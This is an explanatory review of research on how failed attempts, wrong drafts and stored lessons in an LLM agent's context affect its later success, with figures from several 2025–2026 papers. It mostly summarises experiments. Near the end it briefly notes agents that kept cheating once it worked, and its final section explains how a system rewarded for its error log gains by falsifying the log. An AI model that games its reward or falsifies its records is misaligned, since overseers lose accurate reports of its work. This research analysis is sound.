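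Whether feedback beats independent attempts can also depend on how the final answer is chosen from those attempts. *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (2026) tests agents that turn questions into database queries. With GPT-4o, a single query scored 0.527 for similarity to the correct one, and correcting it with feedback from the database raised the score to 0.542. Using the same budget for three independent queries and keeping the first that returned any result lowered the score to 0.467. A better way of choosing among the queries might have changed this result, and the independent queries also used a more random setting.

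Models differ widely in how well they use feedback. On one programming benchmark, Yen and colleagues found that the gap between the best and worst models was 10.8 points after five independent attempts and 51.7 points after five attempts with test feedback. Some models resubmitted the same answer, while others fixed everything the feedback mentioned but broke requirements they had previously met. Replacing the earlier attempts with a summary sometimes lowered the success rate, so an agent can lose useful information when it shortens its record.

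## How failed attempts left in the context affect later steps

An agent with many errors in its history usually does worse on its next step. The errors may cause this, but a hard task also makes both earlier errors and later failures more likely. To separate the two explanations, researchers plant errors in the context and compare how the same model performs with and without them.

### Errors planted in a running total

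*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a long task that needs almost no skill. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn it reads one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the result. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct totals are 88 and then 57.

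All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even Qwen3-32B, the best open model in this test, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

Small error rates do add up. If a model gets each turn right with a constant probability p, it has an even chance of completing

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

turns without a mistake. At 99% accuracy per turn, H is about 69. But Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. This was not because later totals built on earlier mistakes. If a model reported 60 instead of 57 and the next word was worth 25, they counted 85 as correct.

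A model's accuracy may fall over many turns because the context grows longer or because it contains mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with invented ones, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the invented answers were all correct, any loss of accuracy had to come from length. This loss was smaller in larger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, even in the largest models, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

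One possible reason size does not help is that language models are trained to produce likely continuations of their context. After a page of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation, and larger models are better at picking up such patterns.

Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures of agents on more realistic tasks. They estimate that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on simulated household tasks. These figures are rough, because it is a matter of judgement whether an agent was repeating a mistake or just stuck.

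### Wrong drafts of hard problems

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, planted whole solutions instead of single numbers. They tested eight open reasoning models on eight sets of problems, including competition mathematics, science questions and code. Because of the cost, they tested three commercial models, GPT-5 and two versions of Gemini, only on the four competition mathematics sets. Each model answered each problem 16 times from a clean start and 16 times after reading one or two wrong drafts. They prompted the model to check each draft step by step, give a verdict and then write a correct solution.

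One wrong draft in the context lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, from 51.9% to 17.5% on problems from AIME 2024. GPT-5's accuracy on these problems went from 88.8% to 88.1%, a difference of one answer in 160, but it fell by about 6 points on AIME 2025 and on another 2025 competition. Most of the open models lost 10 to 20 points on the mathematics problems.

These figures apply only to fairly hard problems. For each set, Cheng and colleagues chose the three open models with the best scores and kept the problems these models had solved at least twice and failed at least twice. This left 10 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. On all 30, GPT-OSS-20B scored 72.7% from a clean start. The wrong drafts came from the same three models, so a tested model often read another model's mistakes. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, was not one of the three for AIME 2024.

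The instruction to check the draft also accounts for much of GPT-OSS-20B's drop. After reading a wrong draft, the model scored about 34 points below its clean score with the instruction, but only about 11 points below, at 41.3%, without it. The instruction made little difference on these problems for two other open models, Qwen3-32B and Nvidia's Nemotron-32B.

Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to test whether the models were reusing the drafts' reasoning. Each solution to this puzzle forms a tree, with the four numbers at the tips and an operation at each fork. The tree edit distance between two solutions is the smallest number of changes that turns one tree into the other, where each change adds, removes or relabels one point.

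Suppose the numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the wrong draft is (1 + 2) × 3 + 4 = 13. The correct solution (1 + 2 + 3) × 4 has the same tree shape with two operations changed, so its distance from the draft is 2. Another correct solution, (4 × 2) × (3 × 1), is at least 4 changes away.

After reading a wrong draft, the models gave answers closer to that draft than the ones they gave from a clean start. This remained true when the prompt no longer invited them to reuse sound ideas from the draft. Similarity to the draft is not a fault in itself, because a good correction may need only a small change, but accuracy on these puzzles also fell. GPT-OSS-20B dropped from 78.3% to 41.6% with one wrong draft in the context.

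A wrong answer left in the context can affect later answers even without convincing reasoning behind it. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a test of seven open models on multiple-choice science questions, with randomly chosen wrong answers planted in the conversation. When the models answered incorrectly, they repeated a planted answer more than 75% of the time. On a question with four options, random mistakes would match a single planted error a third of the time, and more often if several different errors were planted. The models also became more confident after seeing an answer, even a wrong one.

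### Drafts that may be right

In an ordinary retry loop, the previous answer may be right, and right answers help. With the same checking instruction, GPT-OSS-20B scored 73.1% on the AIME 2024 problems after reading a correct draft. These figures allow a rough calculation of how reliable a draft must be. If it is right 62% of the time, the expected score is

0.62 × 73.1% + 0.38 × 17.5% ≈ 52%

which only equals a clean start. GPT-OSS-20B's own first answers to these problems were right 52% of the time, so on this estimate it should lose by rereading them.

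Cheng and colleagues observed that when GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, accuracy declined gradually from one round to the next. When they instead took a majority vote among independent solutions, accuracy rose steadily as they added more solutions. The model generates each independent solution without the others in its context, so one bad attempt cannot influence the rest.

### Why labelling a draft as wrong is not enough

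If models fail because they do not notice that a draft is wrong, telling them it is wrong should solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues tried a prompt that repeatedly called the draft incorrect and told the model not to copy its answer.

| Model | AIME 2024: clean start | AIME 2024: wrong draft | AIME 2024: labelled wrong | Game of 24: clean start | Game of 24: wrong draft | Game of 24: labelled wrong |
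|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 78.3% | 41.6% | 74.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3% | 43.8% | 25.0% | 77.3% | 56.9% | 62.6% |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8% | 67.5% | 76.9% | 79.5% | 56.7% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 48.8% | 78.5% | 43.4% | 60.5% |

The label usually helped, but every score in the table stayed below the score from a clean start. On the AIME problems, the label made no difference to GPT-OSS-20B, and GPT-OSS-120B did worse with it.

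The main exception was a set of multiple-choice exam questions, on which the label raised Nemotron-32B's accuracy to 80.3%, 13 points above its clean score. Cheng and colleagues note that these questions depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. Ruling out one answer also helps more when there are only a few options than when there are a thousand, as on an AIME problem. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the label did not improve on a clean start for the multiple-choice science questions.

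A draft's steps stay in the context even when the draft is labeled. With the label, the models' solutions to the Game of 24 were still closer to the wrong draft than their clean solutions were.

Gumaan placed a failed tool call in the context of six small models, with 0.14 to 1.7 billion parameters. He measured the effect of the call's text separately from the effect of the label marking it as failed. In all six models, the record of the failure made the same call more likely. Most of the increase came from the presence of the call's text. The label should have made a repeat less likely, but it added to the increase. These models are far smaller than those in most working agents, so the label may work better in larger ones.

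Cheng and colleagues also looked at runs in which the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. In these runs, Nemotron-32B scored 93.3% on the AIME 2024 problems, better than its score from a clean start. GPT-OSS-20B scored only 28.5%, still far below its clean-start score of 51.9%. This comparison favours the models, since they are probably more likely to spot an error in a problem they understand. GPT-OSS-20B's result therefore suggests that recognising a mistake and recovering from it are separate abilities.

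### Failed actions in an agent's history

An agent's history contains failed actions and error messages as well as wrong answers. Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on simulated household tasks and measured what share of the text in each history consisted of such failures. The agent completed 40.1% of the tasks when the share was zero and 6.7% when it was 40% or more.

A gap like this 33-point one could arise even if error text did no harm, so it is not an estimate of that harm. Suppose an agent completes 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, whether or not it makes an error along the way. It makes errors on 10 of 100 easy tasks and 70 of 100 hard ones.

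| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Expected successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors in the history | 90 | 30 | 54 + 3 = 57 | 48% |
| Errors in the history | 10 | 70 | 6 + 7 = 13 | 16% |

The 31-point gap comes entirely from task difficulty. Failure can also produce error text, rather than error text causing failure, because an agent stops once it succeeds but may keep adding failed actions when it is stuck, until it runs out of turns.

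Wang and colleagues' insertion experiment avoids both problems because each comparison continues from the same point in the same task. They inserted either one to three failed turns or neutral turns of the same length, a quarter or half of the way through the task, and left the agent the same number of actions either way. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with an unaltered history.

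| Turns inserted | Point in the task | Failed turns | Neutral turns | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One quarter | −4.7 | −0.9 | −3.8 |
| 2 | One quarter | −5.7 | −3.8 | −1.9 |
| 3 | One quarter | −8.2 | −5.6 | −2.6 |
| 1 | Halfway | −4.3 | −2.3 | −2.0 |
| 2 | Halfway | −6.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| 3 | Halfway | −8.8 | −5.9 | −2.9 |

Neutral text also lowered success, so part of the harm from a failure comes from the space it takes up. The content of the failures lowered success by a further 1.9 to 3.8 points. This is much less than 33 points, but the two figures measure different things. Three inserted turns are a small amount of failure compared with a history in which errors fill 40% of the text, and a larger amount might do more harm.

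Deleting the latest failed turn, by contrast, raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and deleting the latest two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0. Deletion also shortens the history, so these gains combine the effect of removing failures with the effect of a shorter history. The two results are also hard to compare, because only agents that had failed at least twice could have two failures deleted. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that tried an unavailable action and then kept attempting invalid ones. Deleting two failures may help most when an agent is in a loop like this.

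Three repeats of the tests at the quarter mark gave nearly the same results. The repeats used the same tasks and inserted text, so they do not show how large the effect would be with other tasks or text.

### When reasoning protects a model

The experiments seem to disagree about whether reasoning protects models from errors in their context. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier total was wrong. But Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, all of them reasoning models, and Qwen3-32B still lost 24 points on the AIME 2024 problems after reading one wrong draft.

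Both studies tested Qwen3 models, so the difference probably lies in the tasks. In the running-total task, the history contained only the words and the past totals, because the software removed the earlier reasoning. A model could ignore the totals and add up the words again. Sinha and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that it did not refer back to earlier answers. The wrong drafts, by contrast, were full written solutions, and the prompt included an instruction to work through them. Competition problems also have no standard procedure, so a draft can suggest an approach that the model would not otherwise have taken.

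Reasoning may therefore protect a model only if the reasoning starts from the original problem rather than the failed attempt. Neither study tested this directly, but other results from Sinha and colleagues are consistent with it. Gemma 3 models, which have no separate reasoning mode, still self-conditioned when they were asked to work step by step and their flawed working was left in the history. Asking models to recheck the total in every turn did not solve the problem. The Gemma models did better at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking.

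### Removing failures from the context

The simplest remedy is to keep less of the model's history in its context. When Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns of the running-total task, Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer, and the shorter the history, the better it did. This works because the next total depends only on the last total and the new word. An agent repairing software, however, may need an error message from an hour ago, which a shorter history could leave out.

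Cheng and colleagues tried two ways to keep the useful parts of a wrong draft. In one, the model rewrote the draft before using it. In the other, it planned an approach without seeing the draft, then kept only the draft's steps that were correct and fitted the plan. The GPT-OSS-20B results below are from runs without the checking instruction, which neither method used in its final step.

| | Competition maths (HMMT 2025) | Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) |
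|---|---|---|
| Clean start | 58.6% | 47.0% |
| Wrong draft | 42.3% | 26.7% |
| Rewritten draft | 62.2% | 33.3% |
| Filtered draft | 45.8% | 43.7% |

Both methods beat the unedited draft, but the better method differed between the two sets. Both at least double the computation required. On the science questions, GPT-OSS-20B would have done better by starting again.

Training can also teach a model when to start again. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 examples, half with correct drafts and half with wrong ones. The training responses reused the answer from a correct draft, but for a wrong draft they contained an explanation of the error followed by a solution that the model had written from a clean start. Accuracy with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on the AIME 2024 problems, but by only 2 to 7 percentage points on three other competitions. With correct drafts, the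 training lowered accuracy by 22 to 28 points. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers gave smaller gains with wrong drafts, of 2 to 5 points.

### Removing a model's past replies

Ordinary chat programs keep all of the model's earlier replies in the context, including any mistakes. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested whether this helps. They had four models, including GPT-5.2, generate the next reply in real conversations with different parts of the history removed, and GPT-5 judged which reply was better.

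Replacing each past reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping everything, and sometimes better. Reflexion similarly replaces a failed attempt with a short reflection. Keeping only the latest exchange was also often enough. Removing all the replies but keeping the user's messages lowered quality slightly, and removing the whole history lowered it a lot. So little history was enough partly because about 36% of the users' later messages made sense on their own.

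Old replies can also introduce errors. In one conversation, a user asked for code to plot data with one method and later asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting that did not belong in the new version when its earlier code was in the context, but wrote a correct program without that code. Using another language model as a judge, Huang and colleagues found problems of this general kind in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2, or about 14%.

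They then replaced the past replies in most of the flagged cases with unrelated text of the same length, and the problem disappeared every time. This rules out length as the sole cause, but the test is limited because the replacement also removed the code that the model could have carried over. Some of the problems might also have disappeared if the model had answered again with its original history.

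A more direct test used school maths problems whose details the user revealed a few at a time. Models do worse on these than when they receive the whole problem at once, and removing their past replies recovered part of the loss. In some conversations, the model invented a missing detail in an early reply and relied on it until the end.

The model still needs its past replies for some messages, such as when a user writes that "the second one is not working". Huang and colleagues trained a small program to predict, for each message, whether the past replies would help. This kept more than 99% of the performance of the full history but still used 87% of the text, so it is hard to identify which parts of a record to drop, even though most of it is unnecessary.

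### Training agents to make fewer invalid calls

Another approach is to prevent failures from entering the record. Wang and colleagues trained agents with a validity score, the share of an attempt's tool calls that ran without an error. An attempt with no calls scores 0, so an agent cannot get a high score by avoiding tools.

The agent makes 8 or 16 attempts at the same task, and training makes the behaviour in the better attempts more likely. The usual measure of how good an attempt was is its advantage:

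advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Their method, Tool-Feedback Advantage Shaping (TFAS), calculates one advantage for success and another for validity, and then combines them:

combined advantage = (1 − λ) × success advantage + λ × validity advantage

The weight λ was 0.17 for the household tasks and 0.5 for the others. If all the attempts at a task fail, their success advantages are all zero, but the agent can still learn from the attempts with fewer errors.

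A simpler method adds the validity score to the reward before calculating a single advantage. How much validity counts then varies by task. If every attempt at a task fails, the rewards differ only in validity, and dividing by their standard deviation gives these differences full weight, however small the validity bonus.

The table compares these methods with training on success alone. "Error text" is the average share of the history that consists of failed actions and their error messages.

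| Agent and task | Measure | Success only | Validity added to reward | TFAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, household tasks | Success | 17.8% | 20.9% | 24.3% |
| | Error text | 23.7% | 36.1% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, household tasks | Success | 31.2% | 33.6% | 41.2% |
| | Error text | 8.7% | 8.0% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, maths with code | Success | 50.4% | 52.5% | 54.7% |
| | Error text | 1.8% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
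| Qwen3-8B, maths with code | Success | 55.1% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| | Error text | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.6% |

Adding validity to the reward raised success in all six combinations of model and task that Wang and colleagues tested, but it also increased the share of error text in three of them. The largest increase was for Qwen3-4B on household tasks. In that case, the share of attempts with any error fell from 84.2% to 66.7%, but dividing the average share of error text by these figures suggests that error text rose from about 28% to about 54% of a history with errors. The validity score counts calls rather than text, so rewarding it does not necessarily shorten the record of failures.

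TFAS reduced error text and raised success in all six combinations. Success improved more where error text fell more, which Wang and colleagues take as further evidence that old failures harm performance. But this is a correlation across six cases, and it has the same weakness as the original 33-point gap. An agent that has learned which actions are possible will make fewer invalid calls and complete more tasks, even if the text of its failures does no harm.

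## Lessons from mistakes carried from task to task

Most agents that carry experience from one task to the next store lessons instead of whole transcripts. A failed shopping task might fill many pages with searches and clicks, but its lesson might be one sentence about checking the size before buying. Such a short rule leaves out most of the circumstances it came from, and it may be wrong, or correct but given to the agent at the wrong time.

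### ReasoningBank

ReasoningBank, a memory system that Ouyang and colleagues built, stores at most three lessons after each task and never deletes any. The model is instructed to explain why its approach worked if it judges that it succeeded, or what went wrong and how to prevent it if it judges that it failed. By default, the agent sees only the lessons from the most similar past task, and at every step it has to discuss whether to use each one before acting.

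On 684 web-browsing tasks, ReasoningBank raised success by 8.3 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 7.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a set of real software repairs, the two Gemini models gained 4.6 and 3.4 points.

Ouyang and colleagues tested how much the failures contributed by running Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 187 shopping tasks with and without those failures. They did the same for two older kinds of memory. The agent solved 39.0% of these tasks with no memory.

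| What the memory stores | Successes only | Successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons (ReasoningBank) | 46.5% | 49.7% |
| Whole trajectories (Synapse) | 40.6% | 41.7% |
| Reusable routines (Agent Workflow Memory) | 44.4% | 42.2% |

Most of ReasoningBank's gain came from successful attempts. Adding failed attempts helped it solve about six more tasks, but it hurt the performance of a separate system that stores routines. That system couldn't turn a failed attempt into a warning, so it could only store the failure as another routine.

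### Agentic Context Engineering

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a system called ACE that keeps one growing list of lessons, called a playbook. One copy of the model attempts the task and marks which lessons helped or misled it. A second copy works out what to learn from the attempt, and a third writes new entries. Ordinary code then adds these to the playbook and removes near-duplicates. Each entry has two counters, one for how often it helped and one for how often it was harmful.

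This step uses code because a model can lose most of its memory when rewriting it. In one test of an earlier method, a model rewrote its entire memory after each task. After 60 tasks, the memory held 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no memory.

ACE beat strong competing methods by an average of 10.6% on tasks in simulated apps, such as email, and by 8.6% on financial analysis. It could learn without an answer key by using signals such as the results of running its code.

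Zhang and colleagues argue that a playbook should be long and detailed because language models, unlike people, can pick out what is relevant. Later experiments suggest that models often can't do this with lessons about failures.

### Failure lessons that misfire

*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with ACE, tested the effect of keeping lessons from failures in the context all the time. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, built up a memory on 50 tasks and was then tested on 50 others. One set of tasks came from WebShop, a simulated shopping site that gives a reward of up to 1 for buying the right product. The other, Mind2Web Replay, follows recorded visits to real websites and measures the share of steps completed.

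Removing the failure lessons from ACE's playbook raised the average reward on WebShop from 0.335 to 0.391 and completion on Mind2Web Replay from 0.562 to 0.643. In one WebShop task, an agent had three such lessons in its context, all about recovering from unsuccessful searches. It found a matching product, so the lessons didn't apply, but it kept comparing alternatives and never bought anything.

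Deleting the lessons also removes whatever help they gave when the matching failure did occur. Ji and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison in which both agents received relevant lessons from the same fixed playbook whenever they got into trouble. The only difference was that one agent also had the whole playbook in its context throughout.

| | WebShop reward | Mind2Web Replay completion |
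|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 0.251 | 0.533 |
| Lessons shown only after a failure | 0.364 | 0.651 |
| Whole playbook also in context | 0.296 | 0.599 |

Constant exposure cancelled 60% of the playbook's benefit on WebShop and 44% on Mind2Web Replay. Some of this loss may be due to the extra text rather than the advice, since there was no comparison with neutral text of the same length to rule that out.

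These results seem to conflict with ReasoningBank's, where adding failures helped. But ReasoningBank shows the agent only a few lessons from one similar task and makes it consider whether each applies. The studies also used different models, and neither tested which of these differences matters.

### Showing a lesson after the matching failure

Sentry is a program that runs alongside the agent and keeps the playbook out of the agent's context. At each step, it checks the agent's last five rounds of reasoning, action and observation. If the latest action is invalid, such as a malformed tool call, Sentry has the agent rewrite it. If the action is valid but the agent is repeating itself, has stalled or is relying on something it never observed, Sentry assigns the problem one or more labels, such as "over-exploration".

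It then looks for lessons about the same type of failure with at least one label in common. The agent receives up to five of them, along with general advice, and continues the task. An agent that is making progress receives no lessons.

Ten rounds later, a model without access to the task's reward judges whether the diagnosed behaviour has stopped and the agent is making progress again. Sentry stores a new lesson only if the answer is yes. One lesson from WebShop is that an agent running out of actions should narrow its choices or buy instead of starting another general search. The lesson includes the situation that triggers it because the same advice would be poor at the beginning of a task.

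To test whether the guidance caused the recoveries, Ji and colleagues copied the agent's state at 200 points where Sentry had detected such a problem. One copy received the guidance and the other continued without it, and neither received further help.

| | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered from the failure | 33.5% | 60.5% |
| Higher final score | 25 pairs | 74 pairs |

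The other 101 pairs tied. The recovery figures rely on Sentry's own judge, but the final scores come from the benchmarks, so the two results support each other. But the guidance includes both general advice and stored lessons, and this test does not separate their effects. The better evidence for the lessons themselves is the rise from 0.251 to 0.364 on WebShop when Sentry could use its playbook.

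The paired test also shows a weakness in how Sentry chooses what to store. Of the 121 agents that recovered with guidance, 55 had a copy that recovered without it. Nearly half of the recoveries that passed the check would therefore probably have happened anyway, and the lessons stored from them may describe repairs that made no difference.

The timing of guidance and the choice of lesson both affected the reward. When Sentry gave guidance at every scheduled check, whether or not it had found a failure, the WebShop reward fell to 0.136, below the 0.170 of an agent with no help. In another test, randomly chosen lessons gave a reward of 0.33, lessons about the same broad type of failure gave 0.43, and lessons with matching labels gave 0.50.

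Sentry scored higher than ACE on both sets of tasks, with 0.495 against 0.335 on WebShop. The comparison tests more than memory, because Sentry also repairs invalid actions. In a separate test, removing that feature cut its reward by more than a third. Using the two systems together worked best, with a reward of 0.555. ACE gave advice about the task at the start, and Sentry gave advice about failures when they happened.

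Across four benchmarks, Sentry used 1.54 times as many tokens as the agent alone. It was least effective on long software repairs, where it resolved only 34% of the cases in which the agent was stuck. Ji and colleagues tested only two open models, and stronger models may be better at ignoring lessons that do not apply.

### How a deleted rule can return

An agent can relearn a wrong lesson after it has been deleted, using records of what it did while following that lesson. Suppose a shopping agent concludes from one lucky purchase that it should always buy the cheapest match. It follows this rule for a week, and some of the purchases happen to satisfy the customer. Someone then deletes the rule, but the stored trajectories still show the agent buying the cheapest match and sometimes succeeding. When the agent next draws lessons from them, it may write the same rule again.

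Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. Their remedy, Anti-Persistence, stores what happened but not what the agent concluded from it. The memory contains past trajectories and their outcomes. For each new task, the agent uses them in one of four ways:

- It reads the records of similar tasks directly.
- It extracts useful patterns of action from past successes.
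- It writes a general strategy based on past successes.
- It writes rules for avoiding past failures, with one success for contrast.

The agent discards any patterns, strategy or rules when the task ends. To choose among the four modes, it looks up as many as ten similar past tasks and gives each mode a score:

score = average reward + 0.5 × √(ln n / m)

n is the number of tasks it looked up, and m is the number in which it used that mode. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, minus 0.05 if the mode needed an extra call to the model. The average gives more weight to more similar and more recent tasks.

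Suppose the agent has read records directly in six of ten equally weighted tasks and succeeded in three of them. It has written avoidance rules in two and succeeded in one. Reading records has the higher average, 0.50 against 0.45, but the second term adds only 0.31 to its score and adds 0.54 to the score for avoidance rules. The agent therefore chooses avoidance rules, which it has tried less often. As with EXP3, the agent sees the result only of the option it chose, but this selection method does not guarantee low regret.

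Wang and colleagues compared this design with agents that stored only records, only rules, or both. Each agent updated its memory over ten rounds of 50 training tasks, and the table shows its success rate on separate test tasks afterwards. Reflexion, described earlier, writes a reflection after each failure.

| Model and tasks | No memory | Reflexion | Records | Rules | Records and rules | Anti-Persistence |
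|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 29.3% | 46.7% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 33.3% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 33.3% | 45.3% | 45.3% | 37.3% | 35.3% | 46.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout, science | 9.4% | 22.8% | 20.0% | 18.9% | 7.2% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 70.4% | 87.3% | 84.4% | 84.7% | 81.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 36.0% | 47.3% | 50.7% | 38.3% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
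| Qwen3-Coder-Next, science | 27.2% | 33.9% | 43.8% | 34.0% | 36.3% | 52.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B, household | 72.7% | 98.0% | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, shopping | 43.3% | 50.0% | 48.0% | 45.3% | 51.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, science | 44.2% | 44.5% | 51.7% | 46.7% | 56.3% | 54.1% |

Anti-Persistence had the highest success rate in seven of the nine settings. In the other two, both with Gemma, Reflexion scored 0.7 points higher on household tasks, and storing both records and rules scored 2.2 points higher on science tasks. Both gaps are small compared with the variation between runs.

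Adding stored rules to stored records lowered success rates in every setting with Llama and Qwen. With Gemma, which had the highest success rates without memory, it raised them in two of the three settings. A more capable model may write better rules or judge better when they apply.

A more direct test used Anti-Persistence and varied only whether the agent discarded its conclusions or stored them for later. Discarding them worked better in all four settings. On household tasks, Llama scored 54.7% when it discarded them and 26.7% when it stored them, slightly below its score with no memory. The gap was much smaller for Qwen, which scored 96.0% and 92.7% on the same tasks.

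These results show that stored rules can do harm, but not that error reproduction is the cause, because rereading a bad rule also lowers an agent's performance. The evidence for error reproduction is correlational. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule if the agent's success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on other tasks. In most of the six settings, a new rule was more likely to be flagged if it came from trajectories in which the agent had read a flagged rule. The largest difference was 55 percentage points.

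Task difficulty could produce the same pattern. An agent working on hard tasks will fail often, so the rules it retrieves there will be flagged whether or not they are wrong. New rules drawn from those tasks will probably be retrieved for similar hard tasks and flagged in turn. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem but do not report how many rules were in each group. A stronger test would plant a wrong rule, delete it after some tasks, and check whether it returns more often than it arises in an agent that never had it.

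Anti-Persistence would not fully prevent error reproduction anyway. Temporary advice still affects what the agent does, and the resulting trajectory stays in memory.

### Failures that recur despite stored lessons

An agent that stores a lesson may still repeat the mistake. *DeepEdu-F* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a paper about an AI tutor for Vietnamese schools, describes a run of 500 financial calculation tasks in which an agent added lessons to a playbook as it went. The agent answered 142 of the tasks incorrectly. Of these failures, 115 (81%) resembled at least one later failure, and 73 resembled at least five later failures.

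Two failures counted as similar if a program that compares the meaning of texts gave their written diagnoses a similarity above 0.8. All the tasks were of the same kind, so some diagnoses may have been similar even when the mistakes differed. The study also didn't count similar failures for an agent without lessons, which might have had even more of them. The figure shows that the lessons left many recurring problems unsolved, but not that they had no effect.

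More lessons can even make an agent much worse. In another run, Nguyen and colleagues tested labelling items in financial documents with a version of ACE that could add lessons but never change or remove them. Accuracy peaked at 57.0% after 150 tasks. By task 1,000, the playbook had grown to 919 lessons and about 147,000 tokens, and accuracy had fallen to 6.9%. In 72% of the final test cases, the grading program could not find an answer. The model had only 4 billion parameters, so a larger one might have coped better with such a long context.

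Nguyen and colleagues let the agent revise, merge and delete lessons, and added a separate memory of past failures. The agent sees these failures only when drawing lessons from a new attempt, not while doing a task. The memory lets it connect a new mistake to earlier ones and to the lessons that failed to prevent them.

| | Financial calculations | Document labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Adding lessons only | 70.0% | 53.6% |
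| With failure memory | 78.0% | 57.9% |
| With failure memory and all editing | 80.5% | 59.7% |

Merging similar lessons, without the other changes, scored 78.0% and 60.0%. Much of the gain may therefore come from keeping near-duplicates out of the playbook. Each score comes from a single run, and the first column is based on 200 test questions, so a difference of 2.5 points there is five questions.

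### What to store, when to show it and who checks it

An agent should keep records of what it did and how the task turned out, so that it can test a lesson and replace it if it proves wrong. However, a failed attempt in the context can make a model more likely to repeat the mistake. Reliable lessons are also worth keeping, preferably with the conditions under which they apply and links to the attempts they came from. On 30 tasks in simulated apps, Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time with no stored skills, 40% with correct ones and 20% with incorrect ones.

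Advice about how to do a task can be in the context from the start, as in the combination of ACE and Sentry. Advice about recovering from a failure should usually be added only when that failure occurs. This requires a failure detector, and one that intervenes too often can do more harm than having no lessons.

Some systems need a more accurate check on their lessons than others. ReasoningBank's judge was right about whether the agent had succeeded only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks. When Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different accuracy, the agent's success rate hardly changed between 70% and 90% accuracy, though it was highest with a perfect judge.

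Sentry depended more on checking lessons before it stored them. Its WebShop reward was 0.295 when it stored no lessons, 0.343 when it stored one after every repair, and 0.468 when it stored only those that passed the check. Most of the benefit of storing lessons therefore came from selecting them. The judge was the same model as the agent, but it agreed with human reviewers in 81.8% of 99 cases. The reviewers belonged to the research team but did not see the judge's verdicts.

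A stronger model can also check new rules before an agent stores them, but approved rules can still lower success when shown in every task. When GPT-5.5 screened the rules, success on WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. Adding the screened rules to Anti-Persistence as a permanent memory lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

A test, a correct answer or a customer's confirmation, when available, is a better check than the agent's own opinion. Nguyen and colleagues record a failure in memory only if such a check confirms it, which keeps out plausible accounts of mistakes that never happened. But checking the outcome does not show whether the agent reached it in an acceptable way, and some agents with a lasting memory have kept cheating after it worked once.

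## When a system gains by changing its error signal

Suppose two delivery robots each read a log of their late deliveries before choosing a route. The first earns reward when a parcel arrives on time, and the second earns reward when the log lists it as on time. The first robot gains by keeping the log accurate, because a false entry earns it no reward and hides which streets are slow. The second gains by altering the log, because falsely listing a parcel as on time earns the same reward as delivering it on time.

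The forecasters who misreport to repair their calibration are a proved case of a system that benefits from how its record looks. But the argument has exceptions, because a system rewarded for true outcomes can sometimes gain from a false record, and a system rewarded for its record may lose more than it gains by altering it.

### Causal influence diagrams

Everitt and colleagues analyse such cases with causal influence diagrams. Squares stand for an agent's decisions, diamonds for its reward and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision marks information the agent has when it decides.

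An agent can gain by influencing something only if its decisions can affect that thing and the thing can affect its reward. In the diagram, there must be a path of arrows from a decision, through the thing, to the reward. For the robot whose reward depends on the log, the path is short:

decision → log → reward

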